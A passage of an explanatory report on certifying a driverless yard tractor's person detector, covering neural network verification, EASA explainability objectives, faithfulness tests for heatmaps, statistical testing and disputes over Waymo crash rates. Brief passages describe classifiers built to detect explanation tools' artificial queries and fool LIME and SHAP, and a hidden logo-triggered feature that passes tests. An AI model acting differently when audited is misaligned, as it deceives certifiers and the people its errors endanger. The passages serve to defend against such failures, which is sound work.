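Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU can either output zero or pass its input through unchanged. With 300 ReLUs there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although a good verifier rules out most of them without checking each one. Deciding whether a property of a ReLU network holds is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast on every network, and one that was could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. Not every network is hard to verify, though, and researchers have made steady progress on useful ones.

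### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The first prominent example was collision avoidance for drones. The ACAS X systems look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice.

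In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a verifier that could handle these networks. It extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It first allows the ReLU conditions to be violated, then repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. One property they checked was that the network never gives "clear of conflict" as its best advice when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and a few never finished.

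Those networks are still part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's event, in which thirteen tools were tested on 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each tool had 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The smallest networks had a few hundred weights or fewer. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million, and the properties to be verified covered changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The problem closest to the tractor's used a much reduced version of the YOLO object detector on pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier had to show that at least one box would still identify the same object after any small change to the picture.

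The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses the straight-line bounds described above. Ladner and colleagues also report that α,β-CROWN settled 95% of 60,000 image problems within a limit of 1,000 seconds each and ran out of time on the rest. On the hardest of the six networks, it ran out of time on 14%.

However, a verifier often settles a problem by finding that the property is false. One network classified 84% of its test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove that the classification would stay the same for only 66% of them when every pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. The developers had trained this network to be easy to verify, and the pictures were tiny, so the tractor's applicant should expect fewer proofs for a full-sized detector in a freight yard.

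### Can a certifier trust the verifier?

Verifiers are programs and have faults too. The organisers of VNN-COMP give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But they often do not know the correct answer in advance, so if a tool wrongly reports that a property is proved, nobody notices unless another tool finds a counterexample.

Two sets of problems therefore exist mainly to catch errors. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find by ordinary search. The other set consists of logic puzzles with known answers, each rewritten as a small ReLU network so that whether the property holds depends on whether the puzzle has a solution. (The same translation shows why verification is at least as hard as solving such puzzles.) A late bug made the tool Agate submit invalid counterexamples, and the developer of SobolBox states that its positive results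 rest on sampling and are not proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its ranking is impressive, but a certifier would still want to know who has checked the code.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly and allow a deviation of 0.0001 only in the output. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. The tractor's installed network has shortened weights, so a proof about the trained network does not automatically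 cover it. An applicant who relies on a proof should run a second, independent verifier on the installed version and explain how both verifiers handle rounding.

### No formal definition of a person

A correct proof can still establish the wrong property. For image networks, the usual property is local robustness, which means that small changes to one test picture don't change the network's output. For a greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels in which each pixel's shade may change by up to 2 levels, the proof covers 5³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ pictures. All of them would look the same to a person. If the test picture shows a worker, none of them shows the worker one step further to the left, because that would change many pixels by far more than 2 levels.

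Such a proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is correct. A network that reported an empty yard for every picture would be perfectly robust, because its answer would never change. If the network and the labeller both missed a worker, a verifier may prove that the network consistently misses that worker.

The applicant would like to prove that for every picture in which a person stands in the tractor's path, the network reports a person there. Stating this formally requires defining the set X of all such pictures in terms of pixels, and the applicant trained a network because there was no such definition. Faster verifiers will not solve this problem, because they would need the definition too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for safety requirements in general, which concern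 objects and how they are placed and move, while networks receive pixels.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by describing pictures with fewer numbers. In one VNN-COMP problem, a second network generates a road scene from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier checks that the network under test recovers roughly the right distance for every scene in a small range. This is closer to what a certifier wants, but the proof covers only scenes that the second network can generate. Somebody still has to show that it can generate every relevant vehicle and that its pictures match those from a real camera.

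Another problem uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room to work out how each pixel changes when the camera moves. Its proofs cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the tractor moves about 42 centimetres between pictures. Researchers have not yet worked out how to define a set of images that includes every person the system might meet and that a verifier can still handle.

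Other learned components do not have this difficulty. The original ACAS Xu table specifies the right answer for every entry, so engineers can check the network against it. Werner and colleagues describe Safety Net, which combines networks with other means of storage so that the table takes less memory but still gives correct values. Physics can supply specifications for learned controllers. VNN-COMP includes networks that steer simple machines described by two to six numbers, such as position and speed. The verifier has to show, for every state in a bounded range, that the machine obeys its safety limits and that a safe state never leads to an unsafe one. These components have few inputs, each with a physical meaning. Belkacem and colleagues find that verifiers can sometimes cover the whole input range when a network has few inputs, but otherwise mostly prove local properties.

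Zheng and colleagues recommend designing systems with this boundary in mind, so that perception produces an explicit description of the surroundings and formal proofs focus on what the system does with it. The tractor already has such a boundary, because its network passes a list of people and their positions to a conventional braking program. The applicant could prove that the program brakes whenever the list places someone in the path within stopping distance. Local robustness proofs could add evidence that camera noise does not make detections appear and disappear, although the applicant would have to repeat or adapt them after retraining. Only tests with real mechanics can show whether the list includes the mechanic beside the trailer, and they will produce a failure rate rather than a proof.

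## Giving certifiers explanations they can rely on

Tests with real people can show how often the network misses someone, but not why. Suppose it misses two mechanics in the recorded approaches. The cause could be their crouching posture, their dark overalls or the shadow of a trailer, and each would require different training pictures and further tests. The certifier also needs to know whether the network's successes depend on something that could change, such as the colour of the yard's safety vests.

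Research on *explainable AI* has produced many methods for investigating such questions. EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Most methods produce explanations that people can understand, but reliability is harder to achieve because a clear and plausible explanation may have little to do with what the network computed. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects the actual computation.

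### Who needs what

EASA lists four groups of people who need explanations. For the tractor, their needs might look like this:

| Who | What they need to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Which features of a picture the network depends on, and where it performs badly | Throughout development |
| Certifier | Whether people in the yard will always have those features, and whether the tests covered cases where they don't | Before approval |
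| Accident investigator | What the camera recorded, what the network reported and what the brakes did | After an accident |
| Yard supervisor | Why the tractor has stopped and whether it is safe to restart | Within seconds |

The supervisor may need only a message such as "stopped for a person 8 metres ahead". EASA calls providing such information *operational explainability* and suggests judging whether the information is understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of abstraction. EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust, since a warning that the system has malfunctioned will not.

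Engineers, certifiers and investigators want far more detail about the inner workings. EASA expects applicants to provide it at every level of automation, in a depth that depends on how critical the function is. Issue 2 of its concept paper sets three objectives:

- **EXP-01:** list everyone other than the end users who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and assumed expertise.
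- **EXP-02:** describe what each of them needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour.
- **EXP-03:** choose and document methods that meet those needs.

An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output, and the applicant has to state which. For whole models that process images, EASA mentions displaying what parts of the network respond to and finding the inputs that activate them most. For single outputs, it mentions heatmaps and simple approximations of the model around one input. It takes these examples from the report by Cima and colleagues and calls them illustrative, because they apply mainly to computer vision with convolutional networks, a common type of neural network for images. It also expects the methods to change as research and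 standards progress. (Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-08 concern confidence outputs and monitoring in service.)

EASA treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability. Without the confidence it gives in the system's performance and intended behaviour, EASA writes, "AI explainability is impractical". An applicant therefore cannot use heatmaps to make up for poor data management. But EASA concedes that the W-shaped learning assurance process may not make the inside of a neural network transparent enough, so it sets separate objectives for explanation.

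The later texts appear to keep this structure. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports the same division between explanations for end users and those for engineers, certifiers and investigators. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary of the 2025 proposal, places operational explainability under DS.AI.170, a specification on human-centred design. Neither mentions a change to EXP-01 to EXP-03 or EXP-09. An applicant can plan with the Issue 2 objectives but should check the wording of the drafts before agreeing a plan with EASA.

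### Recording enough to explain an accident

Objective EXP-09 requires the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends the data to help the organisation using the system check that it operates safely, the applicant look for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators reconstruct accidents to prevent more of them.

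Recording must start automatically by the time the system begins to operate and continue until the system stops. The data must let people reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation, and follow trends over longer periods. After an accident, investigators also need a record of the system's interactions with its users. The memory has to keep its contents for a long time without power, and anyone entitled to the data needs the tools to read it. A separate recorder can do this, and EASA often considers that option preferable.

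The tractor's recorder has to keep the camera's pictures as well as the list of detected people. If the list alone showed an empty path just before a collision, an investigator could not tell whether low sun had washed out the picture or the network had missed a clearly visible worker. At one byte per pixel and ten pictures a second, the camera produces about 11 gigabytes an hour (illustrative), so the applicant will be tempted to compress the pictures.

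Ordinary picture compression slightly alters the pixels, which, like rounding on the installed computer, can push a score across the detection threshold so that the replay shows a detection that never happened. The applicant could avoid this by storing exact pictures for the last few minutes before any collision or emergency stop, along with the network's version and scores, the scanner's readings and the brake commands. Because the network is frozen, investigators can run it again on those pictures and apply any explanation method, including one developed after the accident.

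### How the methods work

A *saliency map*, or heatmap, colours each part of a picture according to its importance for the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. A function with two inputs shows how this can fail:

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

Suppose a detector's score is f = min(a + b, 1), where a is the visual evidence for a person's head and b is the evidence for their legs. When both are fully visible, a and b are each 1, so the score is 1. If either were slightly fainter, the sum would still be well above 1 and the score would not change. The gradient is therefore 0 for both, and a heatmap based on it would be blank, even though the score depends entirely on the head and legs.

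*Integrated gradients*, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, starts from a baseline without any evidence, such as a black picture. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x. The importance of input i is:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) passes through the points (t, t), where a + b = 2t. Each gradient is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. The method therefore gives 0.5 each to the head and the legs. These add up to 1, the full difference between the picture's score of 1 and the baseline's score of 0.

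But the choice of baseline can hide important pixels. If the baseline is black, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets no importance, however much the network depends on it. A heatmap made this way could leave out a mechanic's black overalls.

Two other popular methods, LIME and SHAP, don't need access to the gradients. They change the input many times and record the effect on the output. LIME fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. In the example, the head adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after the legs, which averages to 0.5. SHAP and integrated gradients agree here, but on a real network, different methods can give different explanations for the same decision.

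Even a faithful heatmap can be ambiguous. If it highlights a worker's chest, the network may be responding to the shape of the body or to the yellow of the vest. *Concept-based explanations* address this by testing how the network responds to concepts that people can name, such as a vest. Engineers collect pictures with and without vests, find the pattern of activity inside the network that separates them, and measure how the score changes as the activity shifts toward that pattern. The result is easier to interpret than a heatmap, but it covers only the concepts that someone thought to test.

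A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. For a picture, the smallest such change is often a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person, so engineers have to limit the search to realistic changes, such as a different coat. In the yard, they can also make the change physically by having the same worker walk the same route with and without a vest.

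*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to reconstruct the network's computation itself, for example which groups of weights detect a leg and how later layers combine legs with other parts. If this worked completely, a certifier could check whether any part of the network responds to vests, but researchers can usually explain only parts of a large network.

An engineer can avoid needing a separate explanation by using a model that is *interpretable by design*, such as a short decision tree or a sum of simple terms. The engineer reads the model itself, so no second method can misrepresent it. This works best with inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as speed or distance, rather than single pixels. A partial solution for the tractor would be to train networks to find heads, torsos and legs separately, then use a written rule to decide whether the parts make up a person. The certifier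 could read the rule, but the part detectors would still be opaque.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

People tend to accept a heatmap that highlights what they would have looked at themselves. This match shows only that the heatmap is a plausible explanation, so researchers have developed tests that compare heatmaps with the network's behaviour.

A *deletion test* removes the parts of the picture that the explanation marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. If the score hardly changes, the network did not need those parts. But a grey patch over a worker's chest makes a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the patch itself rather than what it covers. Engineers can account for this by comparing the result with that of an equally large patch elsewhere, or by filling the gap with realistic background.

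In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no deletions. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the heatmaps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look different. The plain gradient passed, but some popular methods kept producing nearly the same maps, which mostly traced the edges of objects. For the tractor, such a method might outline a worker whatever the network had learned. A method that fails this test is useless as evidence about the network, but one that passes may still be wrong in other ways.

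Explanations should also be *stable*, so that two nearly identical pictures produce similar heatmaps. A common measure divides the change in the explanation E by the change in the input:

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The two-input function shows how much methods can differ in stability. If a and b both rise from 0.49 to 0.51, each plain gradient drops from 1 to 0 because the sum has passed 1, while each integrated gradient only rises from 0.49 to 0.50. But stability does not establish faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable without explaining anything about the model's output.

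All these tests depend on nobody trying to cheat. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a developer could deceive LIME and SHAP, which query a model with artificial variations of an input. They built classifiers that discriminated by race on real people's records but switched to a harmless feature when they detected artificial ones, so the explanations often pointed to the harmless feature. A certifier can make this harder by choosing the methods and pictures itself and running them on the network installed in the tractor. It should also check how the explanation's artificial pictures differ from real ones.

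### When faithfulness tests disagree

Even honest tests can rank the same explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three published criteria and prove that any two of them can prefer opposite explanations of the same output. Two of the criteria apply to an explanation that names a set R of important features. If s(x) is the model's score for input x, they are:

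sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

A good explanation should have low sufficiency, because the features in R are enough to produce the score by themselves, and high comprehensiveness, because the score falls without them. Suppose the tractor's network gives these scores to pictures of one worker (all illustrative):

| Visible parts | Score |
|---|---|
| Vest, head and legs | 0.90 |
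| Vest only | 0.60 |
| Head only | 0.30 |
| Head and legs, with the vest masked | 0.85 |
| Vest and legs, with the head masked | 0.65 |

One explanation is the vest and another is the head. The vest is better on sufficiency, where lower is better (0.30 against 0.60), but the head is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better (0.25 against 0.05).

Both results are correct, but they are relevant to different safety claims. The score with the vest masked, 0.85, supports a claim by the applicant that the network would detect this worker without a vest. If the applicant instead claims that an empty vest hanging on the fence will not stop the tractor, the relevant score is the one for the vest alone. That score is 0.60, above the detection threshold of 0.5, so the tractor might stop.

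The third criterion, *infidelity*, applies to an explanation φ that gives each input a number. It takes a change I, uses φ to predict the effect on the score, and averages the squared error over many changes:

average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

For the two-input function at (1, 1), small changes do not affect the score. The plain gradient, (0, 0), predicts this exactly, while the integrated gradients, (0.5, 0.5), do not. Removing both inputs lowers the score by 1, which the integrated gradients predict exactly and the plain gradient misses. Which explanation ranks higher therefore depends on the size of the changes, even though the formula is the same.

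Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. To turn it into a test, someone has to choose which comparisons to make, what counts as a favourable result, and how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation should justify these choices. Their example is American lenders, who must give people the principal reasons for refusing credit. The law and the form of the notice justify some of the choices in one bank's procedure for selecting reasons, but do not settle others.

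Certifiers of machines have no comparable practice to draw on. Researchers have not yet established which faithfulness test supports which safety claim, or what score would be good enough. Until they do, an applicant should write down the claim before choosing the test.

### Putting a statistical bound on faithfulness

If the certifier and the applicant agree on a test, they still need to know how well the explanations will score on new pictures. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proposes *conformal* methods, which use past scores to bound the next one without assuming a particular distribution.

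As an illustration, suppose the applicant measures the faithfulness of heatmaps for 99 independent pictures from the yard and sorts the scores. The score for a new picture from the same conditions is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 gaps below, between and above them. It therefore has a 10 in 100 chance of falling below the tenth-lowest score, so the applicant can state with 90% probability that the new heatmap will score at least that well. Shakhovska and colleagues would combine such a lower bound on faithfulness with an upper bound on instability. They would certify the system only for conditions in which these two bounds and a separate bound on the reliability of its predictions are all acceptable.

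They found that the bounds can fail for different reasons. One experiment predicted which of about 30,000 Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. As the messages changed between January and May, the share of the model's prediction sets that contained the right answer fell from 93% to 82%, while the explanations changed little. When the researchers cut the training data from 4,000 messages to 300, the explanations moved much further from their reference, but the predictions were less affected. Checking only the predictions or only the explanations would have missed one of these problems.

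Sorting messages is very different from detecting people in a yard, and the bound has limits that matter for the tractor. It holds only while conditions stay the same or change in ways the method can correct for. It also averages over all pictures, so the 10% of heatmaps that fall below it could all show crouching mechanics. If the faithfulness test does not fit the safety claim, the calculation gives a precise bound on the wrong quantity.

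### What practitioners found

Between January and March 2024, researchers from two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Stuttgart asked people in the field whether such methods help in practice. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, report interviews with 15 experts on explainable AI and certification in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

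All 15 considered transparency important, and many had successfully used explanations to find errors, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible, or understand their data. They said explanations commonly failed because the intended audience could not understand them or had no time for them, because nobody had the expertise to check the suggested correlations, or because the method gave different results when repeated. Many teams chose SHAP because it is free and easy to use, although they knew of the criticisms by Slack and others.

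Some interviewees expected explanations to have little influence on certification, because performance thresholds would matter more or because explanation methods could never be robust enough for complex applications. Others thought that anything that exposes defects early should be part of certification, as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least not without user studies.

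Certification bodies check whether the manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and generally assume that the evidence is correct. Two interviewees pointed out that this assumption no longer holds, because a manufacturer can submit a misleading heatmap in good faith. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which current methods hardly allow, or the certifier needs experts who can examine how it was produced.

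The interviews recorded opinions and did not test any method. The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and methods have developed since early 2024. But the distinction between using explanations to find faults and using them to give assurance does not depend on the size of the sample, because an engineer can follow up a doubtful heatmap with a test, whereas a certifier who relies on it as evidence needs to know that it is right.

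A well-known medical case shows how valuable fault-finding can be. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients had a low risk of dying and might not need a hospital bed. The neural networks were the most accurate. But another method, which produced readable rules, found in the same data that asthma lowered the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that the hospital had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances of survival. If a model had recommended treating them at home, some could have died. Tests on the hospital's records would not have exposed the fault, because the records contained the same pattern. The researchers decided against using a neural network, since it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see. This case favours interpretable models more than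 heatmaps, because the warning came from a rule that a doctor could read.

An applicant who wants to use explanations as evidence has to argue that they are adequate for a particular purpose. Francis Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli published a reusable pattern for this argument in 2020. Its top claim is that the model is interpretable enough for its intended context. The applicant supports this claim by showing that the explanation method and format suit the audience, the setting and the time when the audience needs the explanation.

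The pattern makes the interviewees' objection easier to handle. If the applicant claims only that engineers can use a certain kind of heatmap before approval to check whether the tractor's network depends on vests, nobody has to measure explainability in general. However, the pattern doesn't ensure that the heatmaps reflect the network's computation. The applicant still needs a side claim that they do, and must support it with tests like those above.

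### Vests and heatmaps in the yard

Suppose site rules require yellow vests, so everyone in the training pictures wears one. Lorry drivers often get out of their cabs without one. If clothing was not among the parameters used to check the data, nobody would have noticed that the pictures showed only people in vests.

The applicant makes heatmaps for 200 detections and finds that, on average, the vest accounts for 70% of the importance but only 25% of the person's area. Masking the vests lowers the scores much more than masking equally large patches elsewhere. The team then records 100 approaches to people without vests, and the network misses three of them (all figures are illustrative). The heatmaps helped the team decide what to test, but did not themselves establish the fault. In the assurance case, "the network depends on the vest" would be a defeater for the claim that the recordings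 match the people in the yard.

The applicant adds pictures of people without vests and retrains the network. The new heatmaps highlight heads, shoulders and legs. If the deletion, randomisation and stability tests give consistent results, the heatmaps support the claim that, in the kinds of picture examined, the network detects the person and not the vest. This evidence would be useful if the yard later changed to orange vests, although a careful certifier would still ask for some recordings with the new colour.

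The new heatmaps cannot be used to estimate the network's miss rate, because they show only people it detected. A network could use sensible features in every successful detection and still miss one mechanic in 100. The improved heatmaps do suggest another test, on people whose legs are hidden, since a network that depends on legs might miss a mechanic standing behind a trailer with only the upper body visible. A large number of heatmaps does not solve the problem either. The camera takes 34 pictures in each approach, so a thousand heatmaps might come from only 30 approaches. As an illustration, a network that missed one person in 20 would have a 21% chance of detecting everyone in 30 independent approaches.

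With current methods, explanations are a good reason to add tests but a poor reason to drop any, because the second use can make a wrong heatmap dangerous. If a heatmap wrongly suggests that the network depends on vests, the team spends a few days on unnecessary recordings. But if the certifier drops the test on people without vests because a heatmap wrongly suggests that vests do not matter, the tractor may hit a lorry driver.

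### Is explanation necessary if performance is well evidenced?

*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining a model to inspecting a structure, because an explanation can show why the model behaves as it does, not only how well it did in past tests. It suggests checking explanations against conservation laws and other known physics. This suits models of physical processes but not a model that detects people. The paper also acknowledges that a model that never failed would not need explaining to be certified. On this view, certifiers need explanations because they cannot fully trust the performance evidence.

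Society already relies on people who cannot explain themselves in this sense. A driving examiner judges candidates by how they drive, without examining how their brains work. An expert with a background in neuroscience, interviewed by Fresz and colleagues, argued that AI faces stricter demands than any human could meet, because people often decide by intuition and find justifications afterwards. But an examiner can also rely on long experience of how people see. The examiner can assume that someone who notices pedestrians in coats will notice one in a hooded raincoat, while nobody can assume this of a network.

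Shakhovska and colleagues argue mathematically that performance evidence is not enough. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has an extra feature, which adds a large weight to its score when a certain company logo appears on a jacket. If no test picture contains the logo, the networks will give the same test outputs, so accuracy and every other statistic based on those outputs will also be the same. But when a contractor with that logo enters the yard, only one of the networks detects the contractor. In a constructed demonstration, two models were indistinguishable in tests, but the accuracy of the compromised one fell from 0.82 to 0.41 when the researchers activated its hidden feature.

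They conclude that a certifier needs evidence about the inner workings to rule out such failures. This is sound for their example, because a gradient would reveal the weight W even when v is 0, but the argument does not show that explanations will find hidden faults in general. If the second network instead added W × ReLU(v − 0.5), both this term and its gradient would be zero when v is 0, so the gradient heatmaps for the test pictures would be identical too. Someone would have to read the weights or test a picture with the logo to find the fault. The theorem also concerns networks constructed to agree in every test, and Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature.

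How much explanation a certifier needs therefore depends on how much of the claim the tests can support. The tractor works in one fenced yard, where the applicant can record thousands of approaches, and the scanner provides a second defence. A certifier could reasonably accept well-designed tests as the main evidence, use explanations to look for gaps in the tests, and require good recordings in case something goes wrong. The European Cockpit Association's position implies rejecting every network that nobody can follow step by step, which would exclude a detector that might be safer than a tired driver.

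The argument is different for a network whose failure could be catastrophic and that has no independent backup. The permitted failure rate would be too low for any practical number of tests to confirm, so testing could not provide enough evidence of the network's performance. An explanation would have to supply the rest, and current explanation methods are not faithful enough for that. Under Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA will not initially accept learned components at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, however well the applicant can explain them.

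## Estimating residual risk from tests and operation

Most of the evidence for a learned detector in a fenced yard has to come from tests. The tractor's network may miss at most one encounter in 1,000 (reliability engineers call an encounter a *demand*). The perfect score on 100 recorded approaches discussed earlier was weak evidence that the network meets this limit, because even a poor network can pass a short test by luck. The applicant needs to know how long a test must be to make luck an implausible explanation for a pass.

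### Testing without a failure

If a network misses each person with probability p, and one miss does not make another more likely, it detects everyone in n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The applicant chooses n so that a network exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

After 2,995 encounters without a miss, the applicant can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 1,000. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, this means that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no misses would be at most 5%, which is different from a 95% probability that the network meets the target. For small rates, the number of encounters needed without a miss is about three divided by the permitted rate.

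At one encounter every ten hours, the test takes about 30,000 hours. One tractor running 5,000 hours a year would need six years. The applicant could instead mount the camera on ten tractors with human drivers and finish in about seven months. However, people slow down earlier than the braking program would, so the recordings would differ somewhat from those made in driverless operation. All figures are illustrative.

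To support the target of one collision per million hours by testing the whole system directly, the applicant would need about 3 million hours without a collision, which would take a fleet of twenty 30 years. Testing the parts separately appears to take far less work. The scanner is allowed to fail one time in 100, so it needs only 299 tests, and the network needs 2,995.

But multiplying the two results assumes that the scanner and the network fail independently. To check that directly, the applicant would have to observe the scanner in 299 encounters that the network had missed. At one miss per 1,000, that takes about 299,000 encounters, or 3 million hours again. Separate tests therefore save time only if engineering arguments can support independence, for example that a laser does not depend on daylight.

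A single miss does not end the test, but it makes it longer. The applicant now needs the chance of seeing no more than one miss to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.001 this takes about 4,740 encounters, or about 6,300 with two misses. The result mentioned earlier, two misses in 5,000 recorded approaches, therefore does not meet the standard. The observed rate is less than half the limit, but the result supports the claim with only about 88% confidence.

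The applicant also has to fix the rule for passing before the test starts. Suppose it plans to stop after 2,995 encounters if there are no misses, and to continue to 4,740 if there is one. A network with a miss rate exactly at the limit would then have two chances to pass, which would raise its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. A network with half the permitted miss rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss, so an applicant whose network is only slightly better than required should plan a longer test that allows some misses.

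### What driverless fleets have shown

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. With 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph, this would take more than 12 years. Many engineers concluded that road testing could not prove safety before deployment.

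One fleet has now nearly covered that distance, mostly while carrying paying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that police recorded for human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
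|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals here are calculated from the crash counts implied by the published figures (about 183, 80 and 3), assuming the human benchmark is exact. They account only for random variation, not for errors in the comparison.

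*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. Waymo crashes that people would probably or possibly have reported to police occurred at a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). The ratio for crashes with nonfatal injuries was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The reduction varied widely between cities, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on very few miles.

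### Disputes over the comparison

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while federal rules have required Waymo to report even minor contact for most of this period. Waymo therefore raises the human injury benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. This correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

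Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by reading 736 reports from the operators of automated vehicles and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They included the 22% that met this test. Their result depends on what operators choose to write. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify such reports and found that its classifications followed the operators' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

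The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, whereas Teoh and colleagues take the police figures for the whole urban area. The reduction is large either way, at 90% with Waymo's benchmark and 76% with Teoh and colleagues', but an applicant who needed to show an 80% reduction could pass or fail depending on the benchmark.

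Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause injury. Waymo points out that empty cars cannot explain the airbag figures, because its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

A July 2026 report from Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans reached the opposite conclusion about the most serious crashes. It put Waymo's national rate of crashes with serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers, according to Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers*. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* presents this as a comparison with professional drivers, who are a fair alternative benchmark to the average driver.

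There are too few crashes to support the figure, though. Miller (2026) reports in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* that one San Francisco crash, in which a Tesla hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph and one of them bumped an empty Waymo, makes up a third of the statistical case. That implies three crashes in all, and with so few, chance alone gives the ratio of 1.5 an interval from about 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo could be anywhere from three times as safe as the New York drivers to four times as dangerous. Gothamist adds that the researchers themselves cite discrepancies in the city's data on for-hire crashes.

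### Which severities the data can settle

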